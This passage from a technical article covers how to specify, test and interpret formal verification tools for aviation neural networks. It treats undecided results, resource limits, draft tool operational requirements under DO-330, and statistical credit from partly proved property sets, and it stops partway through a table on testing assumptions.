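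Astrée's developers also had to adapt it to this type of program. Early versions raised many false alarms for digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining its current and earlier values. Those alarms disappeared after the developers added a method designed for filters. Other alarms may need similar work, in which case the user has to wait for a new version of the tool.

### Guidance written for machine learning

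EASA's ForMuLA page lists scalability as an open problem but does not describe how the agency will judge an analysis that does not finish.

Several other documents could contain such a rule. In aviation they include EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2), the rulemaking proposals that follow it, the report from the agency's MLEAP research project, and ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard that SAE and EUROCAE have been developing. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety in road vehicles.

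This account does not draw on the texts of those documents or the full ForMuLA report, so it cannot confirm how they treat inconclusive results and partial coverage, whether any of them sets a maximum undecided share, or whether ARP6983/ED-324 has been published. An applicant who wants to propose a threshold should check the current editions and agree on the threshold with the authority before running the verifier.

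### Why the software precedent transfers only in part

The soundness requirement applies unchanged to neural network verifiers, and an unproved property still counts as missing evidence. The difficulty is what engineers can do next.

The Airbus engineers resolved the interpolation alarm by reasoning about the code. The alarm was on a line containing a division, and the divisor came from a table whose entries they could read. In a neural network, an engineer can find the neurons with the loosest bounds, but those neurons' weights come from training and rarely correspond to a fact about the aircraft. The two-unit network used earlier is an exception. Its "unknown" is easy to explain because the two units have the same weights and so must always be equal. The explanation is seldom that obvious in a network with 300 neurons.

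Unit proof also depends on dividing the program into functions with their own requirements. Moy explains that these requirements let a tool verify one function at a time, using the requirements of each called function as a summary of its behaviour. A neuron has no requirement of its own, so the verifier usually has to prove a property of the whole network at once, and an engineer who wants to help has no specified intermediate results to start from.

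Testing is also a weaker fallback for neural networks than for conventional code. Brahmi and colleagues describe a function that checks whether a data transfer has finished by reading a status register once and returning "busy", "error" or "finished". If the proof had failed, three tests would have exercised every branch of the code. The code for a ReLU network typically consists of a few loops that multiply, add and compare the result with zero. One test input can execute all of it, including both outcomes of the comparison, while leaving almost all combinations of active and inactive neurons untested. Complete structural coverage therefore provides very little evidence about an undecided region of the network's inputs.

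Some of the practice for conventional software carries over to neural networks. Engineers can still split the analysis, and they can use a second sound tool on properties that the first left open, as Dassault did. They can also still show that an error is impossible in the real environment. For example, if a verifier leaves part of an ACAS Xu region undecided, they can rule out an error there by showing that no aircraft could reach the speeds and distances in that part. They don't need to understand the network's weights to do this, but the verifier must report the undecided part as a range of inputs.

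## Writing undecided verdicts and resource limits into tool operational requirements

A verifier reports the undecided part of a region as a range of inputs only if its developers designed it to. An applicant can rely on this behaviour only if the tool operational requirements (TOR) include it and a test confirms it. Public accounts of DO-330 give headings that suit any kind of tool and do not prescribe how a verifier should report an inconclusive run, so the applicant has to write that requirement.

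### What DO-330 expects the TOR to contain

The left-hand column below follows a list from a paper by Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues on a trial qualification, published in *NASA Formal Methods* (2017). The right-hand column gives examples of what each item could cover for a neural network verifier.

| The TOR should address | Possible content for a neural network verifier |
|---|---|
| Usage context | The certification objective that the verdicts support, and the networks and properties involved |
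| Operational environment | Processor, graphics processor, operating system, solver and library versions |
| Inputs | File formats, supported layer types, largest network accepted, resource limits |
| Outputs | Verdicts, reasons for undecided verdicts, counterexamples, summaries |
| Required functions | Bounding, splitting, search for violations |
| User information | Which settings to use, and which ones remove soundness |
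| Performance | Time and memory allowed for each property |

DO-330 sets 14 objectives at TQL-5 and 38 at TQL-4. Most of the work at TQL-5 goes into writing the tool operational requirements (TOR) and testing the tool against them. The applicant must also show that the TOR are sufficient and correct. This means checking that they cover the process the tool replaces, as the applicant's certification plan describes it, according to *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE.

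Undecided verdicts complicate that check. Suppose the plan says a verifier will check the head-on property on 42 ACAS Xu networks. If the tool may leave some undecided, no set of TOR can cover the whole process. The plan could instead rely on the tool only for the cases it reports as proved or violated, and name another activity, such as testing, for the rest.

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out the argument behind each qualification level and shows that the TOR must be "complete, accurate, verifiable, and consistent" at TQL-4 and above, but not at TQL-5. "Verifiable" is easy to overlook because DO-330's description of the matching activity omits it, but FAS's *FTP1044* (2020) advises applicants to consider verifiability anyway. A vague requirement such as "the tool shall handle timeouts correctly" would fail this objective at TQL-4, whereas at TQL-5 only the general review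 might catch it.

The treatment of failures also differs between the levels. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that the committee wanted TQL-5 to be no stricter than the older rule, which required a verification tool to meet its TOR "under normal operational conditions". Failure modes and the tool's response to them belong in the tool requirements, a more detailed document that the developer writes and TQL-5 does not require. In Holloway and Graydon's analysis, too, the requirement to define error conditions first appears at TQL-4.

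An applicant who regards timeouts and crashes as abnormal could qualify a verifier at TQL-5 without testing either. This would be a mistake for a neural network verifier, since even the leading tools leave some properties undecided. Reaching a resource limit is part of normal use, and the applicant can state this in the tool operational requirements.

Vendors usually supply some of this material. AbsInt sells qualification kits for its analysers. Its *Qualification Support Kit* (2025) describes TOR that state each function under normal operating conditions and list restrictions such as unsupported code constructs. For purchased tools, Pothon describes how the vendor writes a developer's version of the TOR and the user adds information and limitations for the project. The vendor of a neural network verifier could define the verdicts and reason codes once, and each applicant would add its own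 networks, machines and resource limits.

### The Kind 2 and CodeHawk trials

Kind 2 is a model checker for programs in Lustre, a language for systems that repeat a computation at every time step. In the trial, Rockwell Collins prepared a TQL-5 qualification of version 1.0.1 for checking the mode logic of a flight guidance system. The team wrote 111 requirements covering the Lustre features in use, validation of input files, and properties that the tool must correctly identify as true or false. Because testing can cover only finitely many programs, the team also limited the length of the input.

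The certification experts at Rockwell Collins who reviewed the package judged that it met DO-330. Testing had exposed some errors in Kind 2, but it could still be used because DO-330 allows known errors once the applicant has assessed their effect on the TOR. The paper's description of the 111 requirements mentions properties that are true or false but no third outcome. NASA has published the full list among the trial documents.

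The current Kind 2 manual (2026) lists three results for a property: "valid", "falsifiable" and "unknown". It also explains how the exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends, changed between versions.

| Outcome of the run | Exit code up to version 1.8.0 | Exit code since version 1.9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All properties proved | 20 | 0 |
| At least one property violated | 10 | 40 |
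| None violated, some undecided | 0 | 30 |
| Error | 2 | 1 to 5 |

On most systems, an exit code of 0 means success. Version 1.0.1, used in the trial, follows the older convention, so a script that treated 0 as success would have passed a run with undecided properties and failed a run that proved everything. The new codes fix this, but an option that reserves non-zero codes for errors would make an undecided run return 0 again. An applicant who reads results through the exit code therefore has to specify both the version and the setting of this option in the TOR.

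Kind 2's result files contain more information. In JSON, the tool records the wall-clock limit, the limit on the number of program steps to examine, the result for each property and whether the time limit expired. For an undecided property, it can also record the largest number of steps for which it proved the property, a partial result comparable to the proved part of a region. For the XML format, the manual documents the running time and the timeout flag only for decisive results, so a user who chose XML might not learn why a property was undecided.

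The public descriptions of CodeHawk, an engine for building sound static analysers, are less specific. Kestrel Technology led the study between 2014 and 2016, and NASA lists simulated qualifications of CodeHawk and the model checker Java PathFinder among the study's products. The abstract of *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, gives the study's other subjects as soundness problems in three categories of tools and the risks of chaining tools together. It does not describe how the CodeHawk TOR treat an analysis that times out or ends abnormally. An applicant looking for a precedent would have to search the published case study documents.

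The Rockwell Collins project also tried having the model checker write a certificate for each proof, which a separate and much simpler program then checks (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*). The applicant qualifies this certificate checker instead of the model checker. An undecided property has no certificate, which makes it harder to mistake for a proved one. But the certificate checker processes only the certificates it receives, so somebody still has to count the properties that have none.

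### A draft set of requirements

The requirements in this table are an illustration and not the text of DO-330 or any other standard.

| No. | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The tool shall return exactly one verdict for each submitted property: proved, violated or undecided. |
| 2 | The tool shall return "proved" only if it has established the condition over the whole input region. |
| 3 | If a run ends without a proof or a confirmed violation, for whatever reason, the tool shall return "undecided" with a reason code from a fixed list. |
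| 4 | The tool shall take all resource limits as explicit inputs and record them with the result, together with the resources used. |
| 5 | For each undecided property, the tool shall export the parts of the region that remain open and the output bounds on each part. |
| 6 | Every summary shall state how many properties the user submitted and how many are undecided, even if that number is zero. |
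| 7 | The tool shall return "violated" only if the reported input breaks the condition, without any tolerance, when a reference program runs the network. |
| 8 | The tool shall never return "proved" on the basis of a probabilistic method. |

The reason codes for requirement 3 could be "unknown", "time limit", "step limit", "memory limit", "numerical failure", "unsupported operator", "invalid input", "crash", "not started", "conflict", "within tolerance" and "probabilistic". If the list is fixed, a script can reject any result whose code is not on it.

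Each requirement needs at least one test. In AbsInt's kits, a test runs the tool and, where necessary, compares the result with the documented expectation in a second step. A table links every test to the requirements it covers. The same arrangement works here, provided that many tests have "undecided" as their expected result.

### Verdicts and abnormal endings

Requirement 1 prevents properties from disappearing from the results. Suppose a batch of 45 runs stops after 41, and the results file contains 41 proofs. The file's contents are correct, but a reader could mistake them for the complete set. Kind 2's manual describes a similar case, where the tool reaches its time limit before analysing some components of a program. A tool can avoid such omissions by creating a record for every property before the first run, with the verdict "undecided, not started", and replacing it only when a result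 arrives.

The requirement also prevents the tool from returning two verdicts for one property. A tool that runs several methods in parallel may get "unknown" from one after two seconds and a proof from another after 400. The TOR should state that a decisive verdict replaces an undecided one. If one method reports a proof and another a violation, at least one of them is wrong or they handle rounding differently, so the tool should return "undecided, conflict" and alert the user.

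To test requirement 1, an engineer can submit a batch of ten properties in which one appears twice, delete the network file for another, and stop the batch during the seventh run. The output should contain ten records. A tool that identifies properties by their text would merge the duplicates and return nine.

Requirement 2 guards against the most dangerous fault, a "proved" verdict for a region the tool has only partly covered. This could happen if the program empties its queue of open parts when time runs out and then treats the empty queue as a finished proof, or if it loses a part while splitting.

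The two-unit network from the earlier sections provides a test with a known answer. Its output y is always 0, so the property "y is at most 0.25" is true for x in [−1, 2]. A verifier that halves the region and computes the best linear bounds needs five subproblems to prove it. The tool should therefore return "undecided" with a limit of three subproblems and "proved" with a limit of five. A tool that returns "proved" with a limit of three fails the test, even though the property is true. Running the test with every limit from one to five would also expose a tool that stops one subproblem too early or too late.

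The test properties also need to include false ones whose violations are hard to find, because true properties alone cannot show whether the tool accepts false ones. Benchmarks with deliberately hidden violations, such as SoundnessBench, can supply such properties.

An empty region creates a different problem. If somebody enters 1,800 feet as the smallest distance to the intruder and 1,500 as the largest, no input satisfies both limits. Every condition then holds trivially, so a sound tool may correctly report a proof that is worthless as evidence. The TOR should require the tool to reject such a region as invalid input, and a test with two swapped limits would check this.

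The same requirement has to cover the tool's settings. PyRAT users can switch off the protection against rounding errors, and some combinations of Kind 2's methods cannot prove anything. The tool should therefore record the settings it used, and it should not return "proved" when the user has disabled something soundness depends on.

A verifier that crashes cannot record its own verdict. If it uses too much memory, for example, the operating system may end it without warning, leaving whatever it last wrote in the results file. A small supervising program can solve this by starting the verifier and recording how it ends. The applicant then has to include the supervisor in the qualification, because an error in it could cause a crash to be recorded as a proof.

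Numerical failures can produce a wrong "proved" without any crash. If a calculation has no meaningful result, such as infinity minus infinity, standard floating-point arithmetic returns a special value called NaN ("not a number"). Every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false. Consider two ways to write the final check:

- If the upper bound exceeds 0.25, return "undecided", otherwise return "proved".
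- If the upper bound is at most 0.25, return "proved", otherwise return "undecided".

For ordinary numbers the two are equivalent. If the upper bound is NaN, the first returns "proved" and the second "undecided".

A network with very large weights can test how the tool handles numerical overflow. Two units each multiply an input between 1 and 2 by 10²⁰⁰, the next layer multiplies both results by 10²⁰⁰ again, and the output is their difference. Both values exceed the double-precision maximum of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so they become infinite and their difference becomes NaN. The tool should report "undecided, numerical failure".

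The remaining reason codes need one test each. An engineer can give the tool a network with an unsupported layer type, set a memory limit too small to load the network, or kill the process from outside during a run. Each test should check the reason code as well as the verdict. CBMC, for example, exits with an error code when it runs out of time, so an engineer who trusted that code would look for a fault in the tool instead of raising the time limit.

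### Resource limits and open regions

Nobody can interpret a count of undecided properties without a record of the limits. Ten properties left undecided after ten seconds each call for a different response than ten left undecided after two hours each. Requirement 4 therefore makes the limits part of both the input and the result. Kind 2 already records its two limits, but both are optional and default to 0, which means no limit. A tool that follows requirement 4 would not start until the user had entered a value or explicitly chosen no limit.

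The TOR should also state what each limit applies to. If one limit covers a whole batch, a hard property near the start can use up the time later properties need, so the number left undecided depends on the order of the list. Kind 2 has both an overall limit and a separate one for each analysis. To check that a limit applies per property, an engineer can run the same property alone and then at the end of a list of 50 hard ones. The property should receive the same allowance in both runs.

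Another test should use a network that takes longer to load than the time limit. Some tools may start the clock only when the analysis begins, so loading or translation could run indefinitely. The tool should stop within a stated margin, such as five seconds after the limit, and still produce a complete record.

Engineers may try to verify a property more than once, even when the limits for each run are recorded. A timeout is not evidence against the property, so rerunning the verifier is different from repeating a failed test until it passes, which is bad practice because the failures are evidence of a fault. A sound proof on the fourth attempt is as good as one on the first. The record should still show all four attempts, so that the applicant can reproduce the successful one and estimate the effort for the next version of the network.

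Requirement 5 saves partial results that many tools discard. For the two-unit network with a limit of three subproblems, the tool should export one open part, [−1, 0.5], with an upper bound of 0.33 on y. With a limit of four, the open part shrinks to [−0.25, 0.5]. The tool has not yet bounded this smaller part, but the bound of 0.33 still applies because the larger part contains the smaller one. The TOR should say that an open part inherits the bound of the part it came from until the tool computes a tighter one. Otherwise the tool might export no bound, or a zero from an empty field.

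An incomplete list of open parts can be as dangerous as a wrong proof, because if engineers test only the listed parts, any omitted part is neither proved nor tested. For a tool that splits on inputs, a simple check is to add up the sizes of the proved and open parts and compare the total with the size of the original region. In the example, [0.5, 2] and [−1, 0.5] are each 1.5 long, so together they make up the required 3.

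Rounding in the output can also hide some of an open part. Suppose a tool has proved a property on [1/3, 1], and [0, 1/3] is still open. If it prints 1/3 as 0.333, inputs between 0.333 and 1/3 are reported as proved without proof. The sizes of the printed parts still add up, so the first test would miss this error. The tool should round the limits of open parts outwards and those of proved parts inwards. A split at 1/3 is a good test of this requirement.

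A tool that splits on neurons has to translate its undecided parts before engineers can use them. For each part, it can export a range for every input, with the ranges wide enough to contain the whole part. These ranges may overlap with areas the tool has already proved, which adds some unnecessary work but leaves out no undecided area.

Using the exported parts to reduce testing may raise the tool's qualification level from TQL-5 to TQL-4 for software at levels A and B. The trial paper in Barrett and colleagues' volume gives the example of an analyser showing that a program never divides by zero. The analyser's level rises if the applicant uses that result to drop robustness tests of the compiled program, and not only to review the source code. Skipping separate tests in the proved parts of a region would probably have the same effect.

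Pothon describes a fallback for applicants who cannot get the development records that TQL-4 requires. They can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim credit only for checking the item that the tool analyses directly. In this case, engineers could still use the exported parts to decide where to concentrate further analysis, but not to justify leaving out tests elsewhere.

### Summaries

Requirement 6 makes every summary state the total and the undecided count, because a reader could easily misinterpret a summary like "no violations found" or the exit code in older versions of Kind 2. For example, "45 submitted, 41 proved, 0 violated, 4 undecided" replaces "no violations found in 45 runs". The requirement applies to every output that a person or a script might use, including log files, result tables and the exit code. A summary should print the undecided count even when it is zero, because otherwise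 a reader can't tell whether the count was zero or the tool didn't report it.

The total should come from the list of submitted properties, not the list of results. If four of 45 networks fail to load, a tool that counts its own results may report that it proved 41 out of 41. An applicant can guard against this by using a script separate from the verifier to compare the total with the number of properties in its requirements database.

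A suitable test contains ten properties with known verdicts: six proved, one violated and three undecided for different reasons. The engineer checks that every output format reports these four numbers correctly, then repeats the test with a set of only undecided properties. A script that only searches for the word "violated" would wrongly accept this second set, so the test also checks the software that reads the tool's results.

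### Time limits and step limits

A verifier that times out on one computer can complete the proof on a faster one, so replacing computers can affect tool qualification. According to Pothon, an applicant who changes only the tool's operational environment, such as the workstation, can limit the impact analysis to the user's own activities, without the developer. But if the verifier's resource limits are set in seconds, some qualification tests may return a different verdict on the new machine, and engineers have to explain each difference.

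GNATprove, the proof tool for SPARK (a subset of the programming language Ada), turns the claims about a program into many small conditions and passes each one to an automatic prover. Users can limit each attempt in seconds, in prover steps, or both. A step is a unit of the prover's internal work, so a step limit normally stops the same version of the prover at the same point on a slow laptop and a fast server. However, steps in different provers are not equivalent, and a new version of a prover may need more or fewer steps for the same proof.

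Kind 2 has a similar pair of limits, one on wall-clock time in seconds and one on the number of program steps it examines. The step limit is also meaningful to the user, because if Kind 2 reports that a property holds for the first 20 steps, an engineer can work out how many seconds of flight that represents. An engineer can't interpret the number of subproblems in a neural network verifier this way, because 1,000 subproblems may cover most of the region or very little of it.

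For a neural network verifier, the TOR could make the step limit the normal stopping rule and add a generous time limit as a safeguard. If a property normally reaches its limit of 10,000 subproblems in about five minutes, a 30-minute time limit would stop only abnormal runs. The two limits need separate reason codes because the same properties should reach the step limit on a different machine, whereas a time-limit result may depend on the hardware.

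To test repeatability, an engineer can run the same set twice on one machine and once on another, with identical step limits, and compare the verdicts. Small differences can still occur, so the TOR should state whether the tool has a mode that prevents them, which usually makes it slower. Qualification tests should use that mode when the limit is close to the point where the tool succeeds. A difference between runs must never change "proved" to "violated" or the reverse.

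### Whether to promise a minimum decision rate

None of the draft requirements obliges the tool to decide any property, so a program that returned "undecided, unknown" for every property could satisfy nearly all of them. One might therefore want to add a minimum decision rate, which would naturally go under the TOR's performance heading.

A tool that decides fewer properties than expected creates more work without making any of its proofs less reliable. Suppose an applicant has 2,000 properties and plans for the tool to decide 95% of them. If each undecided property takes two days of further analysis or testing, that work will take 200 working days. If the tool decides only 90%, it will take 400. The shortfall could delay certification, so the applicant should find out about it early.

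Making the rate a requirement for the project's own properties causes difficulties, though, because the rate depends on the network as much as on the tool. Longer training, for example, made Airbus's stress predictor harder to verify. If a similar change pushed the rate below the required minimum, the tool would no longer comply with its TOR, even though the tool had not changed and every proof was still valid. The applicant would then have to amend the TOR or explain the failure to the authority.

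A target can also encourage engineers to raise the rate in the wrong ways, such as choosing smaller regions, adding easy properties or switching off the protection against rounding errors. Switching off that protection would sacrifice soundness.

A more practical requirement is that the tool decide a minimum share of a fixed reference set. For example, the TOR could state that the tool decides at least 180 of the 186 ACAS Xu properties within 116 seconds each on a specified machine. An engineer can verify this in about six hours, even if every run uses its full time. The requirement stays the same when the project's network changes, and rerunning the test after an update would show whether the tool had become less capable.

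The plan should state the expected decision rate for the project's own properties and the effort set aside for undecided ones. A trial on an early version of the network can give a first estimate, which the applicant should update after each round of training. DO-330 requires the applicant to show that the tool meets the project's needs. If the project needs a certain decision rate, the applicant should state it as an assumption of the plan and describe what happens if the tool misses it.

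### Counterexamples within a tolerance

A violation should be easy to confirm by running the network on the reported input, but the result can depend on rounding. VNN-COMP 2026 allows an error of 0.0001 in the outputs, so a tool that reports a violation and a tool that proves the same property can both earn points. A rule that accepts both answers is not useful to an applicant.

Suppose a verifier reports that an input violates the same property, "y is at most 0.25", for a different network. The appropriate verdict depends on the network's output when engineers run it on that input in a reference program that reproduces the deployed software's arithmetic.

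| Output in the reference program | Does it break the condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2510 | Yes, by more than 0.0001 | Violated |
| 0.25005 | Yes, by less than 0.0001 | Violated, but other hardware may disagree |
| 0.24995 | Only if the check allows an error of 0.0001 | Undecided, within tolerance |
| 0.2400 | No | Undecided, with a warning of a possible tool error |

Under requirement 7, engineers in the third case avoid spending time on a violation that does not occur in the deployed network. Recording it as undecided instead of discarding it preserves a useful warning that the output comes within 0.0001 of the threshold. A proof about the mathematical network therefore leaves very little room for rounding in the deployed one. If engineers know only that rounding changes the output by less than 0.001, they must prove that y is at most 0.249, and the reported input shows that this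 stricter property is false.

The tolerance also has to suit the output. If a network scales a distance of 10,000 feet to a range from 0 to 1, an error of 0.0001 corresponds to one foot. For a network that outputs probabilities of one in a million, the same tolerance would be far too large. The TOR should therefore require the tool to accept a user-set tolerance for each output, apply it only to the "within tolerance" code, and record it with the result.

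Engineers can test requirement 7 with a network that returns its input unchanged. They replace the verifier's reported violation with chosen values, such as 0.25005 and 0.24995, and check that the confirmation step returns the verdicts in the table. They should also try an input slightly outside the region, which the tool must reject even if the output breaks the condition.

### Results from probabilistic methods

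The verifier NNV included a probabilistic method based on conformal inference in its 2025 competition entry. Such methods run the network on randomly chosen inputs and derive a statistical guarantee for inputs drawn the same way. They work on very large networks because they do not need to analyse the network's structure.

In the simplest version, the tool draws n inputs independently from a distribution and records the largest output. Let p be the probability that a new input from the same distribution gives an output no larger than that maximum. For any value q between 0 and 1, we can be at least 1 − qⁿ confident that p is at least q. For n = 8,000 and q = 0.999, this gives about 99.97%. If the largest output is below the threshold, the tool can report with that confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs, weighted by the distribution, satisfy the condition.

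A proof covers the remaining 0.1% as well. Suppose a network with five inputs violates the property in a box one tenth as wide as the region in each dimension. The box takes up 0.1⁵, or one hundred-thousandth, of the region. If the tool draws inputs uniformly, 8,000 samples all miss the box about 92% of the time. For a collision avoidance network, such a box could contain a whole class of encounters, with intruders at similar distances, angles and speeds.

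A probabilistic result may be useful evidence, but it is not a proof and does not meet DO-333's definition of a formal analysis. Requirement 8 therefore calls for the verdict "undecided, probabilistic". The record should include the number of samples, the distribution they were drawn from, the share of inputs guaranteed to satisfy the property, and the confidence in that guarantee. A figure such as 99.9% is unclear without the distribution, because uniform sampling gives rare and common flight conditions in the region the same weight.

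The label must state the method that produced the result, which may differ from the one the user selected. A tool might try a sound method first and switch to sampling as the time limit approaches. If it labelled the result with the original method, the user would mistake it for an ordinary proof. To test for this, an engineer can give the tool a true property that its sound methods cannot decide within the limit and leave the probabilistic mode available. The tool must return "undecided", however many samples satisfy the condition.

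## How much credit a partly decided set of properties supports

An applicant with a complete list of undecided properties knows where proof is missing, but not yet what it may claim about the network. If the requirement is that no violation ever occurs in the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which the network is meant to work, a single undecided property leaves the requirement unproved. If the claim is only that violations are rare, some properties can stay undecided, provided the applicant can limit how often their inputs occur in service.

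### Universal and statistical claims

A universal claim covers every input in the domain, for example "in every encounter within the ODD, the network does not advise clear of conflict when a close intruder approaches head-on". Proofs over separate regions establish such a claim only if the regions together cover the whole domain. If 9,999 properties are proved and one is undecided, a violating input may still exist in the undecided property's region, and the 9,999 proofs do not help to rule it out.

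*Reluplex* proved one ACAS Xu property for 41 of 45 networks, or 91%, but that does not make the requirement 91% satisfied, because the system may use any of the four undecided networks in service. The applicant can still claim that the property holds for all 41 proved networks if it lists them. It can also list regions where a property was proved, such as the interval [0.5, 2] from the stopped run on the two-unit network.

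Lists of regions proved safe are usually incomplete. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) explains that, under standard complexity-theory assumptions, no efficient method can return the exact set of regions where a network is provably safe.

A statistical claim limits the probability of a violation on a randomly chosen demand, an occasion when the network has to respond. Aviation already uses such limits for whole systems. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, derives the best-known one from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten subsystems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, and none should occur in the life of the fleet, each failure can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

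Software standards ask for evidence that the software is correct rather than measurements of such failure rates, because the tests could take 114,000 years. A statistical claim about a network can therefore support the aircraft's safety assessment, but it can replace evidence that the network meets each requirement only if the authority agrees. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose reaching that agreement first. The authority would fix an acceptable failure probability and the input domain before the developer used a statistical tool to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

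### The range that undecided results leave

Suppose a sound verifier proves a share P of a fixed list of properties and leaves a share U undecided. The verdicts alone show only that the share of true properties is between P (if all the undecided properties are false) and P + U (if they are all true).

The table applies the calculation to the two CIFAR-10 networks that Ladner and colleagues report for changes of up to 2/255. The proved share is the certified accuracy, so misclassified images count as false properties.

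| Network | Proved | Undecided | Range for the true share | Proved share of decided properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% | 70.7% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% | 70.4% |

CNN-7 has the higher certified accuracy, but its range of possible robust accuracy lies entirely inside the wide network's. The wide network could be up to 12.3 percentage points less robust than CNN-7 or up to 8.6 points more robust. If the same fraction of each network's timed-out properties were true, the wide network would be more robust once that fraction passed 74%. An applicant who needs to demonstrate robustness today has a good reason to choose CNN-7, which has 576 more proofs, but cannot claim that the wide network is less robust.

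The last column leaves undecided properties out of the denominator, which shrinks the gap from almost six points to 0.3. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also leaves out timeouts, but its main results had timeout rates of only 1% to 5%, so the distortion there is small. At a timeout rate of 14%, leaving them out matters a great deal, because it amounts to assuming that undecided properties are true as often as decided ones.

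Testing more images would not narrow the ranges, because the verifier would presumably time out on a similar share of the new images. A larger sample would reduce only the sampling error, which adds about 0.9 points either way if the 10,000 test images are a random sample of the images the network will see.

A fair comparison also needs comparable verifier settings. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration so that tuning would not favour one training method or architecture, but the hardware could process 1,024 subproblems at a time for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 and only 512 for the wide version. Two networks with the same time limit may therefore get different amounts of analysis.

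### Properties, volume and operating probability

The undecided share can be measured as a fraction of the properties, as a fraction of the input space by volume, or as the probability that an input encountered in service falls in an undecided region. These three measures can give very different figures for the same verdicts.

The number of properties depends on how engineers divide the domain. If they use ten equal regions and one is undecided, the undecided share is 10%. If they then divide each of the nine proved regions into ten, the list has 91 properties and the undecided share drops to 1.1%, although nobody has learned anything new about the network.

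Volume does not depend on how engineers divide the domain. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the share of a property's input region in which the network breaks the condition. Its exact method uses a verifier to check whether any input in the region breaks the condition and whether any input satisfies it. The whole region is safe if no input breaks the condition and unsafe if none satisfies it. Otherwise, the method halves the region and repeats both checks on each half. In a small example with a grid of 10,201 inputs, it finds 8,951 violations, a rate of 87.7%.

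Counting violations is harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, like counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. In tests that Levy and Perl describe, exact counting took hours on the ACAS Xu networks and repeatedly timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger problems. With an incomplete verifier, the method can overestimate the number of violations, which errs on the side of safety.

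Volume also depends on the scale used for each input. If a property covers distances from 100 to 10,000 feet and is undecided between 100 and 1,000, the undecided part is 9% of the range in feet but 50% on a logarithmic scale. The violation rate equals the probability of a violation only if every input in the region is equally likely, which is rarely true of air traffic.

Operating probability weights each part of the domain by how often its inputs occur. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells and calculate the overall failure probability as

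λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ,

where wᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the probability of failure for an input from that cell. The weights together form the operating profile.

In the paper's main example, the inputs are points in a square divided into 250 by 250 cells. The average failure probability per cell is 0.0030, but it rises to 0.0049 when cells are weighted by operating probability, because most errors occur near the boundary between the two classes, which runs through a part of the square where inputs are frequent. For a network that reads handwritten digits, weighting reduced the estimate from 0.107 to 0.037. An applicant who uses volume instead of operating probability can therefore underestimate or overestimate the failure probability.

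### A worked case with 10,000 cells

Suppose engineers divide a network's ODD into 10,000 cells of equal volume and check the same condition on each. The verifier proves 9,500 properties, leaves 500 undecided and finds no violations. The undecided cells therefore make up 5% of both the properties and the volume. According to the operating profile, only 0.2% of demands fall in those cells.

The proved cells contribute nothing to the violation probability. In the worst case, every input in the undecided cells is a violation, so

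λ ≤ 0.002 per demand.

The engineers then draw 3,000 inputs from the undecided cells, choosing each one independently and in proportion to the operating profile. None breaks the condition. Let q be the probability that an input drawn this way is a violation. The chance of seeing no violation in 3,000 draws is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q = 0.000998. With 95% confidence, q is no higher than that, and

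λ ≤ 0.002 × 0.000998 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ per demand.

Without the proofs, the engineers would need about 1.5 million violation-free draws from the whole domain to reach the same limit. The proofs reduce the testing by a factor of 500 because they cover 99.8% of demands.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If q were above 0.000998, a clean set of 3,000 draws would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that λ is below the limit, which would also depend on what the assessor believed beforehand. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* shows how to combine cautious prior beliefs with a record of failure-free demands for a system with two software channels.

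A single violation among the 3,000 draws would raise the 95% limit on λ only from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, but it would show that the universal requirement is false.

The calculation is a simplified version of the method that Zhao and colleagues use. They estimate the failure probability of most cells by sampling and set it to 1 for any cell that contains examples of more than one class. For problems with too many cells, they suggest evaluating the most heavily used ones until these cover, say, 99% of the operating probability. Setting the rest to 1 then adds up to 0.01 to the result. They would also accept formal proofs as evidence for a cell. If a proof covers 90% of a cell and inputs are spread evenly within it, the cell's failure probability is at most 10%. (The paper mistakenly sets the failure probability to the proved share, which would give 90%.)

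A verifier can also use the operating profile to select which region to split next. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, always split the undecided region with the highest probability. They use CROWN to prove regions entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and stop when the remaining undecided probability falls below a chosen limit. The probability of satisfying the condition then lies between the total probability of the safe regions and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe regions. This range needs no confidence level, because the method uses samples only to choose where to split.

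Cells of this kind suit networks with few inputs. Ten intervals per input give 100,000 cells for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 10²¹⁶ for the 216 inputs of Airbus's stress predictor. For images, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) evaluate a random selection of small regions and weight the results by the operating profile (*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*). This makes the calculation feasible, but it leaves most of the input space without proof and gives an estimate instead of a guaranteed limit.

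### Testing the assumptions

The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ depends on several assumptions. The table gives an example of how each could fail and the effect on the result.

| Assumption | Example of failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
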